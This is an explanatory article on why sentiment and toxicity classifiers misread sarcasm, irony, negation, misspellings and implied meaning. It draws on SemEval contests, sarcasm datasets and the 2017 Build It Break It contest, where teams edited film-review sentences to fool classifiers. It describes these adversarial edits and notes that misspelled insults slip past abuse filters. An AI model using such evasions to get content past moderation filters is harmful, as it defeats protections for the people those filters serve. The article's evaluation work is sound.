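# How sarcasm, irony, negation, misspelling and politeness broke sentiment and toxicity classifiers

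## How classifiers score a sentence, and what non-literal language asks of them

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, such as a film review or a tweet, as positive, negative or sometimes neutral towards its subject. A toxicity classifier scores a comment or chat message, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely readers are to see it as rude, abusive or hateful. Companies use sentiment classifiers to summarise reviews, survey answers and customer feedback. Website operators and chatbot developers use toxicity classifiers, such as the Perspective API, to filter messages, and either block those that score above a chosen threshold or send them to a moderator.

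From about 2014, researchers showed that sentiment and toxicity classifiers fail on text that people understand easily. Both misclassified sarcasm, irony and figurative language, and toxicity classifiers also failed on negation, misspelling and polite wording. A common explanation is lexical cue reliance. A lexical cue is a word or short phrase that pushes a classifier towards one label, as "idiot" pushes towards "toxic". A classifier relies on such cues when its output follows the word even when the sentence means something else. Judging how well the failures support that explanation requires knowing how classifiers compute a score.

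### Learning from labelled examples

A developer starts with a large collection of labelled texts. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Collecting the labels can take little work. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) used film reviews from an internet newsgroup and took each label from the reviewer's star rating. For toxicity, a widely used collection contains comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, with labels such as threat, insult and obscene.

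The simplest classifier treats a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur but not their order. Pang and colleagues gave their classifiers the 16,165 words that appeared at least four times in 1,400 reviews, and the classifiers learned from training how strongly each word indicated praise or blame. The best versions classified between 80 and 83 per cent of reviews correctly. Two graduate students had each listed words they thought would distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, such as "dazzling" and "terrible", but counting those words classified only 58 and 64 per cent correctly. Some of the useful learned cues were ones that people would be unlikely to suggest, such as "still" or the question mark.

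The same methods were more than 90 per cent accurate when they sorted texts by topic, and Pang and colleagues examined why sentiment was harder. "How could anyone sit through this movie?" is a negative comment with no obviously negative word. Many reviewers also built up an expectation in order to disappoint it, so most of the words in their reviews suggested the opposite of the verdict. One listed a great plot, first-grade actors and a good supporting cast, and then concluded that the film "can't hold up".

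### A toy filter

A small filter with invented weights makes the arithmetic visible. The filter adds up the weights of the words that it finds, together with a constant called the bias, which sets the score of a text without any telling words. The logistic function then turns the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Maximum entropy classification, one of the three methods Pang and colleagues used, reduces to this function when there are only two labels. In the toy filter, the bias is −0.5, and the weights are +2.5 for "idiot", −0.2 for "not", and 0 for "you", "are" and "an".

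| Sentence | Sum (z) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| you are an idiot | −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| you are not an idiot | −0.5 + 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.86 |
| you are an idiiot | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The word "not" barely changes the score because it appears in abusive and harmless comments alike, so training gives it a small weight. A larger weight would not help. For "you are not an idiot" to score below 0.5, "not" would need a weight below −2.0, but then "you are not clever, you idiot" would also score below 0.5, since the filter adds the same numbers for both. Negation changes what another word contributes, which a sum of fixed weights cannot represent.

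The filter fails on the misspelled insult for a different reason. "Idiiot" is not on its list, so the word adds nothing and the bias alone determines the score. Any frequency cut-off like the one Pang and colleagues applied has this effect on rare spellings.

### Classifiers that take in more than single words

Counting short runs of words, called n-grams (bigrams for two words, trigrams for three), helps with negation less than one would expect. The bigrams in "not an idiot" are "not an" and "an idiot", and neither contains both the negation and the insult. The trigram does, but it gets a useful weight only if the whole phrase occurred often enough in training. Pang and colleagues found that adding bigrams to single words did not improve accuracy, and that using bigrams alone lowered it by as much as 5.8 percentage points. They also tried marking every word between a negation and the next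 punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" became a separate item with its own weight, but the gain was negligible. A likely reason is that a long review contains dozens of other cues, so one negated word seldom decides the label. In a five-word comment, one negated word can decide the label, so average accuracy on long reviews doesn't show how well a classifier handles negation in short comments.

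Neural networks replace the single weight with a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. A convolutional network slides a set of small pattern detectors along the sentence, each covering a few neighbouring words, and keeps the strongest response of each. It can learn that "not" just before "good" matters, wherever the pair occurs, but each detector is limited to the words in its window. A recursive network follows the sentence's grammatical structure. It combines the vectors of two words into a vector for the phrase, then combines that with the next phrase, and so on up the sentence tree, so a negation can in principle affect everything beneath it. According to Skeptric's blog post *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a later set of film reviews from Pang and Lee became the basis for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which was used for a well-known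 family of recursive sentiment models.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a pretrained model. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in a very large body of ordinary text, and others then adjust it, or fine-tune it, on labelled examples for a particular task. In BERT, each word's vector depends on all the other words in the passage, so "idiot" after "not an" has a different vector from "idiot" after "you". BERT also splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from its vocabulary, so it doesn't discard "idiiot", although the pieces may retain little of the insulting meaning.

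*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT and fastText classifiers on the Wikipedia comments. FastText averages the word vectors of a sentence and so ignores word order. BERT can take context into account and did clearly better, but it may not always use that ability. If nearly all the training comments containing "idiot" are labelled toxic, a fine-tuned BERT model can reach a low error by giving that word great weight, and training will not correct this until the data includes enough counterexamples.

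### Saying one thing and meaning another

The toy method can misclassify a sarcastic sentence even when it contains no negation or misspelling. For *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013) collected tweets that their writers had tagged as sarcastic, including "Oh how I love being ignored". Suppose a sentiment classifier has a bias of 0 and weights of +2.0 for "love" and −0.6 for "ignored". The sum is 1.4 and the score is 0.80, which is clearly positive.

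The weak negative weight is realistic. Riloff and colleagues point out that people know from experience that being ignored, going to the dentist or shovelling a driveway is unpleasant, so writers rarely add a negative word to say so. They also found that the negative situations in sarcastic tweets varied far more than the positive phrases paired with them. In a classifier's training data, "love" and "enjoy" therefore recur often, while the negative situations are spread over hundreds of different expressions.

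Verbal irony is saying one thing while meaning another, often the opposite. Sarcasm is verbal irony used to mock or criticise a target. Both are kinds of figurative language, which also includes metaphor, simile, exaggeration and other wording that the speaker does not mean literally. In philosophy, implicature is what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She implies that she isn't going, without mentioning the party.

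The term comes from Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, who proposed that people in conversation normally expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims: say what you believe to be true and have evidence for, give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, be relevant, and be clear. When a speaker openly breaks, or flouts, a maxim, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make the remark cooperative. In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed a secret of A's to a business rival, and A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know this. They can see that A does not believe the remark, and that A knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something related to it, most obviously its contradictory, that X is not a fine friend.

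A speaker can flout a maxim while telling the truth. Grice also described a letter of recommendation for a philosophy post that praises only the candidate's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. Every statement in it is favourable and may well be true. The reader infers from what the letter omits that the candidate is no good, but counting its positive words would produce a favourable score.

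On Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker implies from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that speaker and hearer share all of these. This is hard for a classifier because it lacks some of that information. A filter that receives one isolated comment has only the words. A pretrained model also has a good deal of background knowledge from its training text, but it still lacks the context in which someone wrote the comment.

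Philosophers and linguists have objected to Grice's treatment of irony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a truck driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher by phone that the weather is lovely. The dispatcher, in sunny Denver, may have no other way of knowing about the blizzard, so the falsehood may not be obvious to her. Even an obvious falsehood shows only that the speaker means something other than what he said, without showing what he does mean.

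Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, reject the idea that irony reverses a sentence's meaning. In their echoic theory, an ironic speaker echoes a thought that somebody else has had or might have had, or that people in general hold or wish for, and shows a dismissive attitude towards it. For example, when one person promises to be ready at five at the latest, the other, who doesn't believe it, may reply "You're so punctual!" The reply echoes the promise, or the general wish that people be on time. The theory explains why blame through apparent praise is much more common than praise through apparent blame. Everyone wants friends to be loyal and weather to be fine, so a speaker can echo those wishes at any time. An ironic remark such as "John was certainly knocked out early", about a tennis player who reached the semi-final, works only if somebody had expected or hoped that he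 would lose.

The echoic theory implies that irony should make sentiment classifiers err mostly in one direction, by labelling negative texts as positive. It also implies that a program that detects irony and then flips the label will not always get the meaning right. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, imagine a diner who asks after a bad lunch, "Did you remember to get their business card?" The diner is mocking the earlier hope that the restaurant would be worth a second visit, but the question has no opposite to flip to.

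### Three sources of difficulty

Classifiers misread sentences for different reasons, and some errors give more reason than others to suspect reliance on lexical cues. The suspicion that a classifier followed a single word is strongest when a sentence's meaning conflicts with its wording but the sentence contains everything a reader needs to understand it. "You are not an idiot" is one example. "Oh how I love being ignored" is another, for any reader who knows that people generally dislike being ignored.

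Other texts lack the context needed to interpret them. Riloff and colleagues note that the sarcasm in a tweet tagged as sarcastic may lie in a linked page or an earlier tweet. Dinan and colleagues found that whether a message is offensive depends heavily on the conversation around it. A person who saw only the text might misjudge it too, so such an error is weak evidence of how the classifier treats words.

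Altered spelling causes a different kind of failure. "You are an idiiot" is literal, so readers don't have to work out an implied meaning, but the program does not recognise the word. This failure shows that the program depends on exact strings of letters, and it is serious in an abuse filter because anybody can exploit it. A spelling corrector placed in front of the filter could fix it, but would not help with negation or sarcasm.

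### Counting the errors

A toxicity filter can miss abusive text by scoring it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by scoring harmless text as abusive. The misspelled insult in the table is a miss when the threshold is 0.5, and "you are not an idiot" is a false alarm.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, and that a filter flags 80 comments, of which 60 really are abusive. It has produced 20 false alarms and 40 misses. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are right, is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the truly abusive items that it found, is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

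F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a filter cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases. Accuracy makes the same filter look far better. The filter classifies 94 per cent of the comments correctly, but one that never flagged anything would reach 90 per cent.

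About nine in ten of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, so Dinan and colleagues preferred the F1 for offensive comments alone. On that measure, BERT scored 83.4 per cent and fastText 71.4. When they averaged the F1 of both classes, weighted by class size, the scores were 96.7 and 94.8, and most of the difference between the two classifiers disappeared.

All these measures depend on which texts are in the test, and a collection of ordinary comments may contain few negated insults. Researchers who want to know what a classifier responds to therefore often build minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small, deliberate change, such as "you are an idiot" and "you are not an idiot". *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) takes a line of praise from a film review, "As pretty and light as a feather on the wind", and replaces "feather" with "brick". If the label should change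 but the classifier's output does not, the classifier has given the altered word too little weight. In the chapters that follow, a break is an input that people understand correctly and the classifier gets wrong. The exception is the contest for which Mahler and colleagues wrote their pairs, which counted a break only when a system got exactly one of the two sentences right.

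## Sarcastic tweets in the SemEval sentiment tests, 2014 and 2015

People usually write sarcastic tweets for friends or followers, so these tweets show how sentiment classifiers perform on text that wasn't written to fool them. Two SemEval contests tested this in 2014 and 2015. In SemEval contests, organisers release labelled texts, research teams build programs, and the organisers compare the programs' labels for new texts with those of human annotators.

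### The 2014 contest

*SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014) asked teams to label whole messages as positive, negative or neutral. Teams could download up to 10,882 ordinary tweets for training, but obtained close to 9,000 on average. The new test texts included 1,853 ordinary tweets, 1,142 sentences from the blogging site LiveJournal, and 86 tweets that had carried the hashtag #sarcasm. The organisers shuffled all the test texts and did not tell teams where the new ones came from, so teams could not treat the sarcastic tweets differently.

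Crowdworkers labelled the tweets. They saw the sarcastic ones without the hashtag and had to decide whether each was sarcastic. For example, they labelled "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" as negative. The organisers averaged the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets | LiveJournal sentences |
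|---|---|---|---|
| TeamX | 70.96 | 56.50 | 69.44 |
| coooolll | 70.14 | 46.66 | 72.90 |
| NRC-Canada | 69.85 | 58.16 | 74.84 |
| SentiKLUE | 67.02 | 43.36 | 73.99 |
| "Positive" for every text | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.2 |

TeamX had the best score on ordinary tweets, and NRC-Canada had the best on sarcastic ones. Of the 50 submissions, 49 did worse on the sarcastic tweets than on the ordinary ones. The teams had not trained on blog sentences either, yet most programs handled them about as well as tweets, so unfamiliar material alone does not explain the drop on sarcastic tweets.

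The size of the drop is much less certain. With 86 tweets, a program that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so NRC-Canada's loss of 11.7 points is close to what chance could produce, though SentiKLUE's loss of 23.7 points is not. All 50 submissions were also tested on the same 86 tweets, which may have been unusually hard. The mix of labels changed too. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one in the ordinary set, but the sarcastic set had 33 positive tweets and 40 negative ones. A program that labelled every tweet positive would lose seven points from that change alone.

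In a second part of the contest, Rosenthal and colleagues asked teams to judge marked words and phrases within a message. In the tweet about the Sunday shift, the annotators marked "Thanks" as positive although the message was negative. SentiKLUE's score on marked phrases fell only from 84.83 in ordinary tweets to 79.32 in sarcastic ones. It could still judge most of the phrases, but failed far more often on the meaning of the whole message. One would expect this pattern if the systems relied on individual words as cues, and most teams did depend heavily on dictionaries of opinion words. Coooolll, one of only two entries that used deep learning, still lost 23.5 points.

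### Praise for a bad situation

The tweet about the Sunday shift fits an account of sarcasm that Riloff and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They argued that a common form of sarcasm on Twitter contrasts a positive expression with a situation that most people dislike.

Their test data shows how badly this suits a program that adds up word weights. Annotators judged 693 of the 3,000 tweets to be sarcastic. Of those, 77 per cent contained a positive word from a widely used opinion dictionary and only 26 per cent contained a negative one, so a scorer using that dictionary would find praise in them far more often than explicit blame.

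To find the unpleasant situations, Riloff and colleagues wrote a program that learned them from 35,000 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag and 140,000 other tweets. It started from the single word "love" and worked in alternating steps:

1. It collected the short verb phrases that came straight after "love" in the sarcastic tweets, such as "being ignored".
2. For each phrase, it counted how often the phrase followed a positive expression in any tweet, and what share of those tweets were sarcastic. It kept up to 20 phrases for which the share was at least 80 per cent.
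3. It then looked for new positive expressions near the unpleasant situations it had just learned, kept the best of those, and returned to the first step.

The program stopped when no more phrases qualified. By then it had collected 239 phrases for negative situations, such as "waking up early" and "doing homework", 26 positive verb phrases, such as "can't wait", and 20 expressions such as "so much fun".

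One rule flagged a tweet when one of the positive verb phrases came shortly before one of the unpleasant situations, and 70 per cent of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. When the researchers looked instead for a positive dictionary word followed by a negative one, at most 40 per cent of the flagged tweets were sarcastic. This supports the contrast account, because an unpleasant situation was a much better sign of sarcasm than an openly negative word. But the rule found only 9 per cent of the sarcastic tweets. Adding the extra positive expressions raised this to 13 per cent, with a precision of 63 per cent. The lists were short and limited to a few grammatical patterns, so these figures do not measure how much sarcasm takes this form.

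The rule also made mistakes, such as flagging "I love working there" because "working" was on the list of bad situations. Riloff and colleagues hoped that longer phrases would help, since "working on the last day of summer" is more clearly unpleasant than "working". But the list could still miss sarcasm about situations that were not already in the program's data.

### The 2015 contest and its reversed gap

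*SemEval-2015 Task 11* (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2015) was a contest on figurative language. The organisers collected tweets over four weeks in June 2014 by searching for hashtags such as #sarcasm, #irony and #not, and for words such as "literally" that often accompany metaphor. Crowdworkers scored each tweet from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive) for the meaning its author presumably intended. The organisers averaged five to seven scores for each tweet, giving more weight to reliable crowdworkers.

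Of the 8,000 training tweets, 5,000 came from searches for sarcasm, 1,000 from searches for irony and 2,000 from searches for metaphor. Of the 4,000 test tweets, 1,200 came from the sarcasm searches, 800 from the irony searches, 800 from the metaphor searches and 1,200 from general Twitter traffic. These categories are based on which search found a tweet, and nobody checked each one for sarcasm or metaphor.

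The main measure was cosine similarity. It treats a program's scores for all the tweets as one long list of numbers, x, and the annotators' scores as another, y, and compares their directions:

cosine = Σxy / (√Σx² × √Σy²)

The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions. Fifteen teams submitted 29 sets of answers.

| Submission | All tweets | Sarcasm | General tweets |
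|---|---|---|---|
| CLaC | 0.758 | 0.892 | 0.584 |
| UPF | 0.711 | 0.903 | 0.486 |
| elirf | 0.658 | 0.904 | 0.247 |
| CPH, special ensemble | 0.298 | −0.148 | 0.612 |

Almost every program did better on sarcastic tweets than on general ones, the reverse of the year before. Annotators gave the sarcastic test tweets a mean score of −2.02, so a program could do well on them without reading them, and the results don't show that the teams had solved sarcasm within a year. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, a figure assumed here for illustration, answering −2 for every tweet would give a cosine of 2.02 / √(2.02² + 1²), or 0.90, which is about what the leading teams achieved. The general tweets had a mean of only −0.26, so with an assumed standard deviation of 2, the same answer would give 0.13.

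Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that the training data leaned heavily towards negative sentiment. They had also left the hashtags in the tweets and told annotators to take them into account. A program could thus learn to associate "#sarcasm" with a low score and get the right answer by relying on a lexical cue.

The most informative entry, the special ensemble from the University of Copenhagen (CPH), had the highest cosine of any submission on general tweets and the lowest on sarcastic ones, where its scores tended to have the wrong sign. Its mean squared error on sarcastic tweets was 19.3, or a typical error of more than four points on the eleven-point scale. In both contests, doing well on ordinary tweets did not guarantee doing well on sarcastic ones. The 2015 results also show that a program can get sarcastic tweets right by predicting negative sentiment everywhere.

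### What writers meant and what readers saw

Both contests used hashtags to find sarcasm, which are only a rough guide. When Riloff and colleagues removed the hashtags from 1,600 tweets, their annotators judged only 713 (45 per cent) to be sarcastic. "The most boring hockey game ever" reads as a plain complaint without its #sarcasm tag. Searching by hashtag also misses some sarcasm. The annotators found 29 sarcastic tweets among 1,600 random ones without the tag. These findings cast some doubt on the 2014 labels. Of the 86 tweets in that test, 33 were labelled positive, and some of those may be sarcastic complaints that annotators took at face value because the hashtag was missing. If so, a classifier that made the same mistake would have been marked as correct.

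Oprea and Magdy distinguished intended sarcasm, which the author means, from perceived sarcasm, which readers think they see. For *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), they asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Each user also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it plainly. After checks, the collection had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 other tweets. None of them carried #sarcasm or a similar tag, which suggests that collections based on hashtags miss much ordinary sarcasm.

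Three outside annotators then labelled the test tweets by majority vote. They missed 26 of the 87 tweets (30 per cent) that their authors had meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 were sincere. Their F1 against the authors' labels was 0.616.

Existing sarcasm detectors did far worse. The best, a neural network called MIARN, looks for clashes between pairs of words, an approach consistent with the contrast account. It had an F1 of 0.874 on a collection labelled by hashtag and 0.364 on iSarcasm. These scores are not strictly comparable, because F1 depends on how common sarcasm is in each collection. But labelling every iSarcasm tweet sarcastic would give an F1 of about 0.3, only slightly below MIARN's score.

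One of the tweets thanked somebody "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings" and added that they had not disappointed. The tweet's author explained that the writer at a book signing had berated the author. The tweet mentions no unpleasant situation, so a detector has no contrast to find, and a reader who was not at the signing could easily take it as sincere thanks.

Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, measured how often readers ask for context when judging whether a comment is ironic. Three students labelled 3,020 Reddit comments. After giving a first answer, they could ask to see the surrounding thread, the linked article and the commenter's earlier posts. They did so for 30 per cent of the comments on average, though one asked for 12 per cent and another for 56. One student consulted the context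 354 times and withdrew a first judgement of irony in 86 of those cases.

All three asked for context on a comment that began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz". It appeared in a forum for conservatives, where praise for Senator Ted Cruz might well be sincere, but its author had repeatedly mocked him elsewhere. After seeing this context, all three decided it was ironic.

Wallace and colleagues next trained a classifier on the words, word pairs and punctuation of the comments. Its F1 was 0.383, and its strongest cues included the exclamation mark, "yeah" and "oh". The odds of an error were about 2.6 times as high for comments on which somebody had asked for context, even after the researchers controlled for whether the comment was ironic. They did not test whether a classifier would do better with the context, so the result is a correlation. It suggests that many failures on sarcasm come from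 missing context, which makes them weak evidence that classifiers rely on lexical cues. The tweet about the Sunday shift is better evidence, since nearly every reader understands it without added context.

### Detecting sarcasm and judging its sentiment

Pretrained models closed part of this gap. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes iSarcasmEval, a contest in which writers again labelled their own texts. In the English test set, 200 of the 1,400 texts were sarcastic, so labelling every text sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.25. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.275 and a fine-tuned BERT scored 0.348. The winning team scored 0.605 by combining three larger pretrained models and adding other sarcasm datasets to the training data.

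That score is close to the 0.616 of the human annotators on iSarcasm, but the two tests differ. For the English test in 2022, the organisers asked people to write sarcastic texts, and someone who is sarcastic on request may choose a more obvious form than someone writing to friends. Extra training data did not help every team. *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) found that adding sarcastic headlines and a general collection of sentiment tweets made its model worse, and attributed this to differences in how the datasets were collected and labelled.

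The 2022 entries are also too old to show how well the language models of 2025 and 2026 detect sarcasm. Newer models do not remove the difficulty over labels. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compares large language models on six earlier collections, including the tweets of Riloff and colleagues, the iSarcasmEval texts and a large set of tweets tagged by their writers. Readers labelled the Riloff tweets, while writers labelled their own iSarcasmEval texts, so a model that judges sarcasm as readers do may score well on the first collection and poorly on the second.

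Even perfect sarcasm detection would not be enough to determine a tweet's sentiment. All 86 tweets in the 2014 test came from a search for sarcasm, but annotators labeled only 40 of them negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have matched the annotators less than half the time. In the 2015 test, programs could also give a sarcastic tweet a suitably low score without identifying it as sarcastic.

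Tweeters' explanations of their sarcasm in iSarcasm show why flipping the literal sentiment is unreliable. One tweet called meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop the worst part of giving up cigarettes. The wording is negative, but the writer's plain version said this was one of the easier parts, which is hardly praise for giving up smoking. Another tweet was about a gambler who had cashed out a bet for 5,000 when it would have won him 295,000: "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while". The wording is mildly favourable, but the writer was playing down a devastating loss. To judge the sentiment, a program must know about the 295,000, which the tweet does not mention.

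## Film reviews edited to fool sentiment systems, 2017

Sarcastic tweets differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so a classifier's lower score on them does not show which difference caused the errors. Minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only slightly, test this more directly. In 2017, linguists and computer scientists held a contest in which teams made such pairs by editing sentences from film reviews. Some of the edits used sarcasm or implicature.

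### How the contest worked

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues organised the contest, called "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", and describe it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). They were dissatisfied with the usual way of testing language programs, which is to split one collection of texts into a training part and a test part. Both parts then contain the same kinds of sentences in the same proportions, so a program can ignore anything rare, such as negation, and still score highly.

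The idea came from a panel discussion in 2016. The moderator, Chris Dyer, claimed that he could construct an example to defeat any model built without linguistic knowledge, and according to the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, most of the panellists agreed. The organisers adapted the format of an earlier contest about finding bugs in software, and ran theirs in three phases:

1. "Builders" trained programs to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative towards the film. They submitted their programs' labels for 500 new sentences.
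2. "Breakers" studied those labels and then made minimal pairs by editing sentences from a further set of about 500. They also supplied the correct label for both sentences in each pair.
3. The organisers shuffled the sentences from all the pairs and sent them to the builders, who ran their unchanged programs on them.

A pair of sentences broke a system only if the system labelled exactly one of them correctly. If it got both wrong, it might be unable to handle that sentence in any form, and the edit would not show what caused the error. The instructions gave the example of changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a program that treats "mad" as a negative word would get only the first one right.

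The training data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences are from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each sentence had a sentiment value between 0 and 1. The organisers counted values below 0.4 as negative and values above 0.6 as positive, and removed the sentences in between. This left 6,921 sentences. Builders could also use labels for about 167,000 phrases within them.

Outside builders entered three of the six systems, and the organisers added the other three. *Strawman* (Cho, 2017) describes one outside entry, a deliberately simple program that averaged the vectors of a sentence's single words and word pairs. Each of its five small networks took at most 20 minutes to train on a laptop. A team from the University of Melbourne entered two convolutional networks, one trained on whole sentences and the other on phrases. The organisers added their own bag-of-n-grams program, which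 used runs of up to three words; DCNN, a convolutional network from Oxford; and RNTN, a recursive network from Stanford.

Of the four teams of breakers, those from Ohio State University and Utrecht University wrote their edits by hand. The Melbourne team and VTeX, a company in Vilnius, generated theirs with programs and picked the usable ones. The breakers had seen how the systems labelled other sentences, but they could not test their edits on the full set of systems before submitting them.

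### The Ohio State edits

Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State submitted 99 pairs of original and edited sentences. They grouped their edits into four kinds: those that changed grammar or word endings, those that changed the literal meaning in some other way, those that relied on general principles of conversation (pragmatics), and those that relied on knowledge of the world. In each of these examples, the original sentence was positive and the team labelled the edited one negative.

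| Original | Edited version | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks | "terrific" in quotation marks | 6 of 6 |
| I think it's a sweet film | I think it's a film | 5 of 6 |
| The performances are uniformly superb | The marketing was uniformly superb | 6 of 6 |
| As pretty and light as a feather on the wind | "brick" for "feather" | 5 of 6 |
| An inspiring story for teens and up | An inspiring story for racists | 6 of 6 |
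| School of Rock made me laugh harder than any movie I've seen this year | "less" for "harder" | 6 of 6 |

The scare quotes around "terrific" distance the writer from the word and make the sentence sarcastic without changing any of its words. The next two edits, like Grice's letter of recommendation, imply criticism by leaving out the expected praise. A reviewer who can only call a film "a film" presumably has nothing better to say about it, and one who praises the marketing has avoided praising the performances.

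Readers can only understand the examples about the brick and the racists if they know that bricks are heavy and that a recommendation to racists is an insult. In another edit that relied on knowledge of the world, the team took a sentence that praised a film for having the creepy elegance of a Dario Argento horror film, and replaced the Argento film with a Jim Carrey comedy. All six systems still labelled the sentence positive, although Jim Carrey comedies are not known for creepy elegance.

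The School of Rock sentence, by contrast, is entirely literal, and a reader can tell from it alone that the reviewer hardly laughed. All six systems still labelled it positive. The word "laugh" presumably counted as praise, and "less" did not cancel it. This failure is better evidence than the one on "terrific" that the systems relied on individual words, because the difficulty of recognising a speaker's attitude cannot explain it.

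Other edits turned criticism into praise. One reviewer had complained that the film-makers seemed to have read a glossary of film clichés and "took every cliche in there". The team changed "took" to "avoided", and all six systems labelled the result negative. The systems tended to keep the original label in both directions, so their errors were not just a bias towards praise.

Another edit changed only the word order. A reviewer wrote that a film's sentiments were right on the money, but the execution never quite filled him with holiday cheer. Mahler and colleagues swapped the halves on either side of "but", so the praise came last, and labelled the result positive. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that only adds up single-word weights must get exactly one of them wrong. Four of the six systems mislabelled the edited version. Adding word pairs helps little, because the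 swap changes only the pairs at the joins.

Data cleaning is a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures on scare quotes. Cho removed quotation marks from Strawman's training data, so the program could not have learned how they change the meaning of the word inside them. Strawman's failure is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier of its type could learn to recognise this form of sarcasm.

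### Questions, hypothetical praise and an "A+"

In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, the Utrecht team of Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) decided what a sentence meant differently, by asking themselves whether they would watch the film after reading the comment and whether the comment was likely to come with five stars. They found that the systems made the most errors on words that convey a judgement without being positive or negative in themselves, such as "hardly", "supposedly" and "could have".

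Their simplest example of hypothetical praise changes "is" to "could have been" in the favourable sentence "Pride and Prejudice is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation". Almost all the systems labelled the original correctly but missed the change. As with the School of Rock sentence, the text contains everything a reader needs, and the conclusion that the film fell short hardly depends on tone. Adding "try" had a similar effect, because saying that somebody tried to do something suggests that they did not succeed.

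In another edit, the team turned "An exceptional science fiction film..." into a question, "Is this an exceptional science fiction film...?" They labelled it negative, since a reviewer who thought the film exceptional would have said so. Many of the systems labelled it positive. Mahler and colleagues edited the same sentence to say that many people had called the film exceptional but the reviewer couldn't see why. Five of the six systems still labelled this version positive. This failure is more convincing than the first because the reviewer openly disagrees with the praise, whereas the question could also be a neutral opening to a review.

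Staliūnaitė and Bonfil also wrote praise almost entirely in negative words. They added a grade to a dismissive comment to make "Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense. A+", and labelled it positive. In another example, they put a list of a film's faults in quotation marks and added the retort "What do they know". No system classified either example correctly. The team suspected that the programs filter out special characters such as the plus sign, which would have removed the grade before the programs weighed the words. The positive label is also debatable, since a reader might take the "A+" as affection for an enjoyably bad film or as more mockery.

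Other edits separated feelings about the film from feelings about something in it. In one pair of sentences, a film was funnier than expected, first because of its sharp dialogue and then because of its horrible dialogue and abysmal acting. "Funnier" is praise in the first sentence and ridicule in the second. The team also used proper names to express an opinion, replacing "Shakespearean in its violence" with "EL James-ian in its violence" and making a matching change at the end of the sentence. EL James wrote *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Only a few systems missed this change. More failed on "hardly". When the team wrote that *Munich* was "hardly more measured and classy" than Spielberg's action films, about half the systems recognised the sentence as negative.

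### Fresh new work and dull new work

Ettinger and colleagues published how each system labelled a small sample of the pairs. They picked pairs on which the systems disagreed, so the sample is not representative. In one of the Ohio State pairs, the original sentence began "Proves that fresh new work can be done in the horror genre" and added the condition that directors follow their own shadowy muse. The edit changed "fresh" to "dull". The breakers gave "sarcasm (single cue)" as their reason for expecting the edit to fool the systems.

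| System | "Fresh" (positive) | "Dull" (negative) | Broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | positive | positive | yes |
| Bag of n-grams | positive | positive | yes |
| DCNN | positive | positive | yes |
| Phrase-based convolutional network | negative | negative | yes |
| Sentence-based convolutional network | positive | negative | no |
| RNTN | positive | negative | no |

The edited sentence sounds sarcastic. Writers use "proves that ... can be done" for achievements that people had doubted, but nobody doubted that a horror film could be dull, so the reviewer seems to be congratulating the director on something worthless. Only the congratulation is insincere, however. The reviewer literally means that the work is dull, and a reader who missed the sarcasm would still know that the review was unfavourable.

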